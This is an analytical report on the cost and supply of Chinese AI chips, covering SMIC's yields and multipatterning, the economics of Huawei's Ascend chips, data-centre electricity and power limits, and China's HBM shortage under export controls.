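Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. A designer trying to catch up with Nvidia would normally use more silicon, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably used less because of yield.

Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in violation of export controls, and the stock was due to run out by mid-2026. The 950 has to rely much more on SMIC. At the defect density in the example, one SMIC wafer would supply enough working dies for 7 chips of the 910C's size or 25 of the 950's. Each 950 has 40% less logic area than a 910C, but Huawei would still get about twice as much working silicon per wafer by making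 the 950.

The example may overstate the 950's yield, because it uses the defect density of N+2, while SMIC makes the 950 on the newer and more complicated N+3. If N+3 has more defects, small dies have an even greater advantage. The same arithmetic explains why SMIC had given only a small share of its 7 nm capacity to Ascend chips by 2025. Phone processors made better business sense because their dies are much smaller.

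### How multipatterning works

SMIC's defects come partly from multipatterning, which it has to use for its finest layers. A DUV machine can't print lines closer than about 80 nm, measured from centre to centre, in one exposure.

The most direct method is to expose and etch one set of lines, then expose and etch a second set in the gaps. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or the spacing comes out uneven. Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by using a single exposure:

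1. The fab prints temporary lines 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film off the flat surfaces. A strip of film remains on both sides of every line.
3. It removes the original lines. Two strips are left where each line stood, now 40 nm apart.
4. It uses the strips as a stencil to etch the layer below.

In quadruple patterning, the fab treats the strips as new lines and repeats the second and third steps before etching. Ahmad and Wagner inferred this sequence from the fins of N+3's transistors. SMIC appears to print lines 128 nm apart and halve the spacing twice, to 64 nm and then 32 nm.

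Both methods produce long, unbroken lines, so the fab has to cut them into separate wires. Each set of cuts needs its own mask and exposure. *Extension of DUV Multipatterning Toward 3nm*, an analysis on the industry site SemiWiki, predicts that the finest layers will need two cut masks each.

Every added step takes machine time, keeps the wafer in the fab longer and creates another chance of error. If the film is slightly too thick, the wires come out with different widths. In N+3's finest wiring layer, the widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. If a cut lands slightly to one side, it can damage the neighbouring wire.

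ASML once estimated that a 7 nm process needs 34 lithography steps with DUV alone and 9 with EUV alone, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, an article written before either version was in production. As an illustration, if each step ruined 1% of the remaining dies, 91% would survive 9 steps and 71% would survive 34.

The extra exposures themselves are fairly cheap. The equipment maker Applied Materials put the cost of one EUV patterning pass at about $70 per wafer, plus $350 million of equipment for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*. Spreading the equipment cost over five years brings the total to about $130 per wafer. The SemiWiki analysis found that two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that four DUV exposures cost less than two EUV exposures.

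*Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) is less favourable to DUV. It compared ways of printing very fine lines and found similar costs for DUV and EUV with all yield losses set to zero. EUV was cheaper overall because it lost fewer dies and took less time. Chip engineers quoted by Asia Times said that making 5 nm chips with DUV could cost several times as much as with EUV. Judging by the two cost studies, a difference that large would have to come mainly from yield and lost production time.

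### DUV by choice at 7 nm, by necessity at 5 nm

TSMC used DUV for its first 7 nm process because EUV machines were not yet ready for mass production, so using DUV at 7 nm does not by itself show that a chipmaker is behind. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, judged multipatterning cheaper than EUV at the time. Intel's head of lithography hardware said that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three DUV masks, along with other process steps, to be worth its cost. Few layers of a 7 nm chip met that condition.

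More chip layers need multiple exposures at 5 nm. A Korean press report reproduced on the SemiWiki forum said the node requires four or more exposures with DUV, compared with one or two with EUV. TSMC moved to EUV at 5 nm, but export controls prevent SMIC from doing the same.

SMIC's N+3 process is close to this boundary. It already uses quadruple patterning for its finest layers, and SMIC would have to use it on more layers to match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner consider each required change plausible on its own, but they expect making them all together to be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error.

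If the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs, the remaining manufacturers could still use EUV wherever it saved money, including at 7 nm, as TSMC already does in its N6 process. Much of the yield penalty described here would therefore apply only to a country under export controls.

### The same chip on four processes

A newer process fits more chips on a wafer, but each wafer costs more. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), a report by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated the net effect for a chip with a fixed number of transistors. The last row below is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

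| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Implied chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

These figures are from 2020, the year 5 nm production began. They suggest that manufacturing would have cost no more at 7 nm than at 5 nm, and about 40% more at 16/12 nm.

The chip in the example measures about 600 mm², evidently at 5 nm. If yields were the same on every process, it would need about 1,070 mm² at 7 nm and 3,600 mm² at 16/12 nm. Both areas exceed the reticle limit, so the versions made on these older processes would also incur the cost of joining several dies.

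Jones (2020), in the SemiWiki article *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argued that CSET's wafer price was too high at 5 nm and too low at 90 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. CSET wrote off 25.29% of the remaining equipment value each year. TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten, so even a new 5 nm fab loses slightly less than 20% a year. CSET also assumed that depreciation makes up the same share of the price on every process. According to Jones, foundries earn lower margins on new processes and higher margins on old ones whose equipment they have paid off. Jones's company sells competing cost models, but his point about depreciation rests on TSMC's own disclosures.

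The correction writes off 20% of the original investment each year and leaves the rest of CSET's method unchanged. It raises the estimated cost of the 7 nm chip to about $285 and lowers that of the 5 nm chip to about $188, making the 7 nm chip roughly 50% more expensive. The scaling estimates in *Defying Moore* also show a higher cost at 7 nm, about 19% more per transistor than at 5 nm.

According to Jones, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the fab has fully depreciated its machines, and foundries typically keep part of the saving. After a cutoff, a government that owned such a fab could therefore obtain wafers for less than the market price. SMIC is still depreciating its newest lines, and it expects its total depreciation to rise by about 30% in 2026 as new fabs come into use, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026).

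### What wafers cost now

Leading-edge wafers have become much more expensive since CSET's estimate. TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer and may charge $45,000 for a 1.4 nm wafer, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC 1.4nm process node to require $45K silicon wafers*, which cites the Taiwanese newspaper China Times for the second figure.

SMIC does not publish prices for its 7 nm wafers. The most specific figure is from early 2024, when three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable 7 nm and 5 nm processes. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* summarizes their account. Adding that premium to CSET's 7 nm price gives $13,100 to $14,000 per wafer. A year later, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) gave a premium of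 up to 50% for 5 nm wafers, which is so similar that it may have the same origin.

SMIC's management describes its prices differently. In August 2026 its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said there was still a big gap between the industry's leading wafer prices and SMIC's, and that the company would seek "fairer pricing" from customers (Pan and Baptista, Reuters). The two accounts are compatible if Zhao was speaking of SMIC's whole range. The company sold the equivalent of 2.9 million 200 mm wafers in the second quarter for just over $3 billion, or about $2,300 per 300 mm wafer. At that average, most of the wafers must have been made on much older processes, so the figure provides little information about the price at 7 nm.

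SMIC's wafer prices are rising, and Chinese designers under export controls have few alternatives. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity. Its average price rose 5.7% in that quarter, after an earlier increase reported in Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%*.

### Conflicting reports of SMIC's yields

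SMIC does not publish its yields either. Several figures come from news organisations quoting unnamed people. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) summarises one from Reuters, and Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* relays another from the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* includes Bloomberg's figure for the chip designer Cambricon.

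Other estimates come from analysts. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* report estimates from the banks Mizuho and Morgan Stanley. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes the bank TD Cowen and the consultant Sam Wang.

| Origin | Date | Product | Yield on SMIC's 7 nm-class process |
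|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Nov 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% |
| Financial Times | Feb 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40%, up from 20% |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | Ascend 910C | About 30% |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 |
| TD Cowen | Mid-2025 | Mainly phone processors | 60–70%, up from under 40% in 2023 |
| Sam Wang | Mid-2025 | Phone processor to large AI chip | 46% to 25% |
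| Bloomberg | Dec 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% |

Die size accounts for much of the spread in yield estimates. TD Cowen gave its estimate while discussing shipments of Huawei phones, which use small processors. If 60–70% of 137 mm² dies work, the formula gives yields of 22–35% for a 400 mm² die and 8–18% for a 665 mm² die. Bloomberg's 20% figure for Cambricon's largest dies is therefore about what a process that yields 70% on phone chips would produce.

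The 910C yields of 30% and 40% are harder to explain, because for a 665 mm² die they would imply that SMIC's phone chips yield about 80%. Huawei may have counted dies with some faulty units switched off, or the figures may cover dies made by TSMC as well as SMIC. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C.

Some of the disagreement is real, because estimates differ even for the same chip. Trivium China mentions a reported 50% yield for the 910B in late 2024, and Morgan Stanley estimated 30% the following year. Wang's yields also fall more slowly with die size than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a drop from 46% to 25% corresponds to a die 1.8 times as large, but a large AI die is about five times the size of a phone processor. His model must therefore include losses that do not depend on area, or defects that cluster.

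TD Cowen's estimate is probably the most useful, because the bank based it on checks with suppliers and tied it to a high-volume product. Wang calculated his "with certain assumptions" that LaPedus does not list. The press figures depend on sources with an interest in how Huawei and SMIC look, and the 40% carried by TrendForce and other outlets comes from a single Financial Times report. SMIC's accounts don't settle the matter, because explanations differ for the fall in its gross margin from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025. The company attributed the fall mainly to depreciation, while the Chinese news site Sina attributed it to poor 7 nm yields.

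Evidence for 5 nm-class production is more limited. In mid-2025, TD Cowen believed SMIC's "5.5 nm" process was still on a pilot line with yields below 20%, and Wang estimated yields of 15–36%. SMIC has since brought N+3 into mass production, but the yields reported for 7 nm mostly refer to the older N+2.

### The cost of one working 7 nm die

These figures allow a rough cost estimate for the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die. The SMIC rows use CSET's 7 nm wafer price plus a 45% premium, or about $13,600. The TSMC row uses CSET's price and assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which is typical of a mature process.

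| | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Cost per working die |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, if 70% of phone chips work | 35% | 51 | $270 |
| SMIC, if 60% of phone chips work | 22% | 32 | $420 |
| TSMC | 67% | 96 | $97 |

SMIC's die costs about three to four times as much as TSMC's would. The lower SMIC yield is a third of TSMC's, close to the figure the Financial Times' sources gave in 2024 for SMIC's 7 nm process. At the higher yield, a 665 mm² die would cost about $950, so two would cost $1,900, compared with $540 for the two dies in the 950.

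Wafer prices from 2020 are a weak basis for estimating costs in 2026, and N+3 is probably more expensive than the 7 nm processes behind the reported premium. But the two logic dies account for only 3–4% of the roughly $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for the version of the 950 with high-bandwidth memory, so even doubling their cost would matter little. Logic silicon also appears to be a small part of the cost of the older 910B. Morgan Stanley expected each 910B to cost Huawei RMB50,000 (about $7,000) in 2025, several times what its single logic die would cost on these assumptions.

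Poor yield therefore limits how many chips SMIC can make more than it raises their price. A wafer supplies enough logic dies for 16 to 25 Ascend 950s at SMIC's yield, compared with 48 at the yield assumed for TSMC.

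## Electricity use and total cost of computing

Chips made on older processes use more energy for the same work. This raises the electricity bill, which is small compared with the price of the chips. It also reduces the computing power that a data centre can deliver from a fixed power supply, which can cost the owner far more than the extra electricity.

### The electricity bill for one chip

A chip that draws 700 W, like the fastest version of the H100, uses about 6,130 kWh if it runs at full power all year. Cooling and power conversion raise this to about 8,000 kWh, assuming an overhead factor of 1.3, which costs about $560 at 7 cents per kWh. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives average industrial prices of 6 cents in China and 9 cents in the United States. The 8,000 kWh estimate is on the high side because the largest American operators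 report overheads of 1.08 to 1.18 and few chips run at full power all the time.

The H100 sold for $34,000 at its release, according to Epoch AI, so a year's electricity costs 1.6% of the purchase price. The ratio has changed little since. Nvidia's newer GB300 costs roughly $40,000, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with a 2016 chip, and a chip drawing 1,000 W would use about $800 of electricity a year, or about 2% of that price.

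Developers have typically used a generation of AI chips to train frontier models for about four years, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress. The table shows the electricity bill for an H100's worth of computing power if each operation took one, two or four times as much energy as on an H100.

| Energy per operation | Electricity per year | Cost per year | Four-year bill, relative to a $34,000 chip | Four-year bill, relative to a $7,000 chip |
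|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8,000 kWh | $560 | 7% | 32% |
| 2× | 16,000 kWh | $1,120 | 13% | 64% |
| 4× | 32,000 kWh | $2,230 | 26% | 128% |

Morgan Stanley expected each Ascend 910B to cost Huawei $7,000, the figure used in the last column. A buyer paying Nvidia's prices could tolerate even the fourfold electricity bill, but for a government that obtained chips at cost, electricity could become a larger expense than the chips.

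Rental prices also suggest that electricity is currently a minor cost. IFP lists the median price that cloud companies charge for servers with eight Nvidia chips. The electricity costs below use the same overhead and price per kWh as before.

| Chip | Process | Rent per hour | Maximum power | Electricity per hour | Share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | $3.76 | 3.5 kW | $0.32 | 8% |
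| A100 | 7 nm | $11.00 | 6.5 kW | $0.59 | 5% |
| H200 | 4 nm | $22.58 | 10.2 kW | $0.93 | 4% |
| B300 | 4 nm | $41.24 | 15.1 kW | $1.37 | 3% |

### Computing power from a fixed supply

The second effect appears when a site cannot get more power. Its computing power is then:

`computing power = site power / (overhead × energy per operation)`

If energy per operation is k times as high, the site delivers 1/k as much computing power, however cheap the electricity is.

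Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimated k for the CloudMatrix 384, a Chinese system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. They compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The table combines their figures with the power and bandwidth figures that ChinaTalk used.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
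| Peak 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 600 | 145 | 4.1 |
| Power per petaflop (kW) | 2.0 | 0.81 | 2.5 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system is faster than Nvidia's GB200 system, but it uses 2.5 times as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic and 1.9 times as much for work that depends on memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a slightly lower figure of 2.3 times for arithmetic.

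These ratios compare specifications, so they don't show how much electricity each system uses on a real job. Huawei later published its own measurements of the CloudMatrix running a language model. According to Tom's Hardware, the system produced more output per unit of peak speed than Nvidia's chips do with a widely used software package. That suggests the CloudMatrix can use its peak speed well, but output per unit of peak speed doesn't account for power use.

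According to Wccftech, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips were 30–50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, so they would need 1.4 to 2 times as much energy for the same work. The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Its peak speed is less than a sixth of the H200's, but its memory is still fast, so the comparison probably refers to running models rather than to peak arithmetic.

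The older process accounts for only part of the factor of 2.5. In the scaling table from *Defying Moore*, a 7 nm transistor uses 1.4 times as much power as a 5 nm one. The rest comes from chip design and the optical network that links so many chips. TSMC made most of the 910C's dies, so the factor of 2.5 includes little of any extra energy that SMIC's own process would use.

### The cost of a 400 MW site

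ChinaTalk calculated how many AI systems a 400 MW data centre could power. Cooling, ordinary processors and storage would leave 312 MW for AI systems, enough for 2,154 of Nvidia's racks or 520 CloudMatrix systems. The Nvidia racks would have a combined peak speed of about 388,000 petaflops and the CloudMatrix systems about 156,000, again a ratio of 2.5.

ChinaTalk also estimated costs over three years, assuming the equipment draws 60% of the site's power on average. Dividing these costs by peak speed gives the cost per petaflop. The electricity row is recalculated from ChinaTalk's prices.

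| Cost per peak petaflop | Nvidia system in the US | Huawei system in China |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware | $14,400 | $26,700 |
| Construction | $10,300 | $15,400 |
| Electricity for three years | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Total | $26,200 | $44,500 |

Computing power costs 1.7 times as much at the Chinese site. Electricity accounts for only 5% of the difference, but construction accounts for 28%, also because the chips are inefficient. A data centre's construction cost depends mainly on its power capacity, so a site with less computing power per megawatt spends more on buildings and electrical equipment per petaflop. China offsets part of this by building for about $6 million per MW, compared with $10 million in the United States.

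The cost ratio falls to 1.3 on ChinaTalk's own measure, which estimates usable speed from memory bandwidth. The hardware prices are the weakest part of the comparison. A reader commented that Nvidia's chief executive usually puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at $40–60 billion, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about $26 billion. If hardware costs more than ChinaTalk assumed, electricity is an even smaller share of the total.

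The limit on a site's power can matter much more than its electricity bill. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models a 100 MW American site worth roughly $10 billion. It estimates that doubling the electricity price would cost the owner $441 million over twelve years, about 4% of the site's value. Chips that needed twice the energy would add about as much to the bill if the site could draw another 100 MW.

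If the site could not get more electricity, it would deliver half the computing power. The paper puts the revenue of a new site full of Blackwell chips at nearly $200 million a month, so the owner would lose nearly $100 million a month, or $441 million in about five months. Cheaper chips would offset some of the loss, as would higher rents if computing power became scarce.

### Where power is scarce

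Access to power limits many data centre projects in the United States. New power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two years in the early 2000s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Delivery of large transformers takes more than two years. Many companies have installed gas turbines at their data centres to avoid the wait, but one of the largest turbine manufacturers is sold out through 2028. These companies accept more expensive electricity because a year's delay would cost a 100 MW site about $550 million, which is more than a doubling of the electricity price would cost it.

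China has much more room than the United States to increase its electricity use. It generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. The newsletter ruima puts capacity additions at 429 GW in China and 51 GW in the United States. These capacity figures overstate the difference in usable supply, because wind and solar plants produce their full output only part of the time. Still, Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres will need, according to Fortune (2026).

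China's AI chips need very little of its electricity. A million Ascend 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems would draw about 2 GW including overhead, or less than 0.2% of the country's electricity. Patel and colleagues concluded that China is short of chips rather than power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that it can power every chip it can plausibly make. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese data centres are idle, partly for lack of advanced chips.

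Individual sites can still run short of electricity. Connecting a data centre to a high-voltage substation takes at least three to five years, according to a state grid company engineer interviewed in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*. In that company's area, northern Hebei, data centres already use more than 10% of the electricity. China's energy administration expects computing centres to use 800 billion kWh in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025. That would be about 6% of national consumption. The country as a whole can probably supply this, but some regions may struggle.

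If the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs, power would probably become less scarce in the United States for a time. Companies have planned data centres for a rapidly growing supply of chips, and most of those chips would not arrive. The companies could fill the empty space with less efficient chips and keep using old ones they would otherwise have replaced.

Power would become a serious limit again if mature fabs replaced much of the lost supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that leading systems' computing power per watt had grown 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of newer chips. If the paper's trends continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW and be 100 times as fast as xAI's Colossus, the largest in March 2025, which drew 300 MW. At Colossus's efficiency, the 2030 system would need 30 GW. With 7 nm A100s, which use about twice as much energy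 per operation as the chips in Colossus, it would need about 60 GW.

### Electricity prices and subsidies in China

Electricity is a small share of total costs, but several Chinese companies complained to regulators that domestic chips were expensive to run. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia then offered to cut the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Data centres that use foreign chips do not qualify. Tom's Hardware puts the reduced price at about 5.6 cents per kWh and adds that cash incentives could cover about a year's running costs. All these details come from the same Financial Times report, which relied at least partly on unnamed sources.

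The prices are hard to reconcile. If 5.6 cents is half the normal price, the full price is about 11 cents, almost twice ChinaTalk's national average. Fortune reports prices of 25 cents in Beijing and Shanghai and as low as 5 cents in western provinces such as Gansu, without mentioning the subsidy.

At ChinaTalk's average prices, the electricity for each operation costs about 1.65 times as much on a CloudMatrix in China as on Nvidia's system in the United States. The newsletter ruima puts the ratio at about 1.4. On either estimate, a subsidy that halved the Chinese price would bring the cost below the American level. Trivium China (2025) sees the subsidies as an attempt to use one of China's few advantages in AI infrastructure, its cheap and abundant power. However, subsidies cannot increase the computing power of a site that has reached its power limit.

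### Whether older chips merely cost more

Experts disagree about whether advanced chips are essential or only cheaper to use. In 2020, CSET argued that the energy costs of older AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels", making it "virtually impossible" to stay at the frontier of research without the newest chips. Kumar, a professor of computer engineering, argued in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI" and that a country without them can use more chips, write better software and save on other expenses. Kumar acknowledges that older chips use more power but expects China to supply it.

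CSET's argument applies less to 7 nm chips than it first appears to. A companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), estimated that state-of-the-art chips were at least ten times as cost-effective as old ones over three years. It defined "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm or below, which includes 7 nm.

Electricity's share of the total cost depends on the cost of the chip. Buteau describes a model, apparently CSET's, in which the energy to run an old chip can cost more than producing it. This is plausible when production is cheap. CSET put the cost of making a 7 nm chip at $233, less than half the $560 annual electricity bill calculated above. The same bill is minor compared with a market price of $34,000.

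Budgets have also grown since 2020, when CSET wrote that training a leading model could cost $100 million. A tenfold penalty would have raised that to $1 billion. In 2026, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

IFP's more current estimates of the penalty for using weaker chips mainly compare Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, with the newer Blackwell generation. For training, IFP found that an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than a Blackwell B300 cluster of the same speed. If developers learned to train in 4-bit formats, which Hopper chips don't support, it would cost about five times as much. For inference, the H200's costs range from about the same as the B300's to five times as high, depending on the workload.

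TSMC makes both generations on its 4 nm process, so none of this premium comes from an older node. IFP's method can also be applied to the A100 and V100, which were made on older nodes. IFP assumed servers account for 71% of a B300 cluster's cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. It used rental prices to compare server costs and assumed networking costs rise with the number of chips. The table applies these assumptions to IFP's server data, with the cost of the B300 cluster set at 1.

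| Cluster with the same peak speed | Servers | Networking | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (4 nm) | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| H200 (4 nm) | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| A100 (7 nm) | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.31 | 3.04 |
| V100 (12 nm) | 2.33 | 6.84 | 0.83 | 10.00 |

The comparison uses 8-bit speeds for all the chips except the V100, which has only a 16-bit figure. (IFP labels the A100's speed as 16-bit, but the number matches its 8-bit peak.) Energy accounts for about a tenth of the A100's additional cost. Networking accounts for more than half, because matching the B300 cluster takes seven times as many A100s. IFP found the same effect with the B30A, a proposed chip with half the speed of a B300 at half the price. A B30A cluster that matched the B300 cluster would cost 20% more, and that increase is almost exactly the cost of doubling the network.

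The threefold premium is probably too high for a new 7 nm chip, because the A100's design dates from 2020. The V100's tenfold premium is even less reliable, since no one would give such a slow chip the same network connection as a B300. For the Ascend 910C, IFP's comparison with the H200, combined with the CloudMatrix's energy use, implies a premium of about 1.8-fold, close to the 1.7-fold premium from ChinaTalk's data. The real figure is probably higher, because IFP considers Huawei's chips less reliable and their software prone to malfunctions.

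On cost alone, these estimates support Kumar's view that work on 7 nm chips is expensive but possible. His argument also requires enough chips, however, and higher spending cannot overcome a shortage of supply. IFP expected China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. Whether the extra cost is affordable also depends on the size of the project. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, so tripling it would add $14 billion, which a large company or a government could afford. For the system they project for 2030, with $200 billion of hardware, tripling the cost would add $400 billion.

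## Memory, packaging and the linking of many weaker chips

Each AI chip package needs HBM and dense wiring to connect it to the logic dies, so making more logic dies does not automatically produce more AI chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese fabs could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but that Chinese memory makers would supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000.

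### China's shortage of HBM

Each 910C carries eight HBM stacks of 16 GB. China made very little HBM of its own in 2024 and 2025, so Huawei relied on foreign memory. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million between 2 December 2024, when the US government announced controls on HBM, and 31 December, when companies had to comply. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

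Patel and colleagues expected a shortage by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later model has the stockpile lasting somewhat longer and running out in 2026. The model divides Huawei's 2026 production by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
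| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the least certain, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

Most of China's HBM will have to come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It takes about five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip, so wafers started after July count towards the next year's chips. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will compete with Huawei for the memory.

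On these figures, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese producers, and 11 times as much in 2028. CXMT could increase its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to convert its lines slowly, because wafers it moves to HBM can't be used for ordinary memory (DRAM). *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier. The company credited higher output and a shortage that had raised DRAM prices.

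### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT has begun making HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's B300. In October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that 20–30% of its output worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests, and that it would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

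More recent estimates of CXMT's HBM3E yield differ. Nomura put the yield after final testing at about 25% on 3 December. Two days later, Morgan Stanley wrote that production had started in November with a yield of about 40%. The Korean journalist 장 (2026) reported both figures in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. The banks may have measured yield at different stages, since a stack can pass earlier checks and fail the last one.

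Small differences in the success rate of each layer have a large effect on the yield of a stack. If an HBM stack has eight memory dies and every one has to work and bond properly, a 40% yield means that each layer succeeds 89% of the time, while a 70% yield requires 96%. CXMT could therefore improve quickly, and 장 mentions Chinese industry forecasts of 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly started at 10–20% in 2024.

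In addition to the yield problem, the opening of CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of that year. Chinese AI chipmakers are buying foreign HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Popa. Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised their chip prices by 20–50% in September as memory became more expensive.

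### What slower memory costs

The Ascend 950PR avoids the HBM shortage by using what is probably a form of LPDDR, the memory found in phones. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities. The chip has the same logic dies as the 950DT and nearly as much memory, 128 GB compared with 144 GB, but its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) instead of 4 TB/s.

Whether this matters depends on the workload. A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it can read each of the model's parameters from memory once and use it for thousands of words. During decode, the chip produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read the parameters again for each token.

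If a model's parameters occupy 80 GB, reading them takes 50 milliseconds on a 950PR, which limits a single answer to 20 tokens per second. The limit is 50 tokens per second on a 950DT and 100 on a B300, whose memory delivers 8 TB/s. A chip can serve several users each time it reads the parameters, so they share the reading time. But it must also store and read a separate record of each conversation, so long conversations remain slow.

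Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale, or for training them with modern reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so decode makes up much of the computing. Huawei addresses this by reserving the 950PR for prefill and giving the scarce HBM to the 950DT, which handles decode. This makes slower memory useful, but the number of HBM chips still limits how much text a data centre can generate.

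Slow memory also limits a slow chip less than a fast one. Huawei's 950PR has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than Nvidia's B300. At its peak 4-bit speed, it performs 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 1,700 for the B300. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost identical specifications to the 950PR, and Epoch AI also considers it suited to prefill.

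### What would survive the loss of Taiwan

If the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs, memory would probably be much less scarce than logic. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to figures in Popa. SK Hynix and Samsung make their memory dies in South Korea, and Micron, which has the smallest share, would lose only its Taiwanese production. The supply of leading-edge logic dies would fall much further, so many of today's HBM buyers would have no logic dies to attach the memory to.

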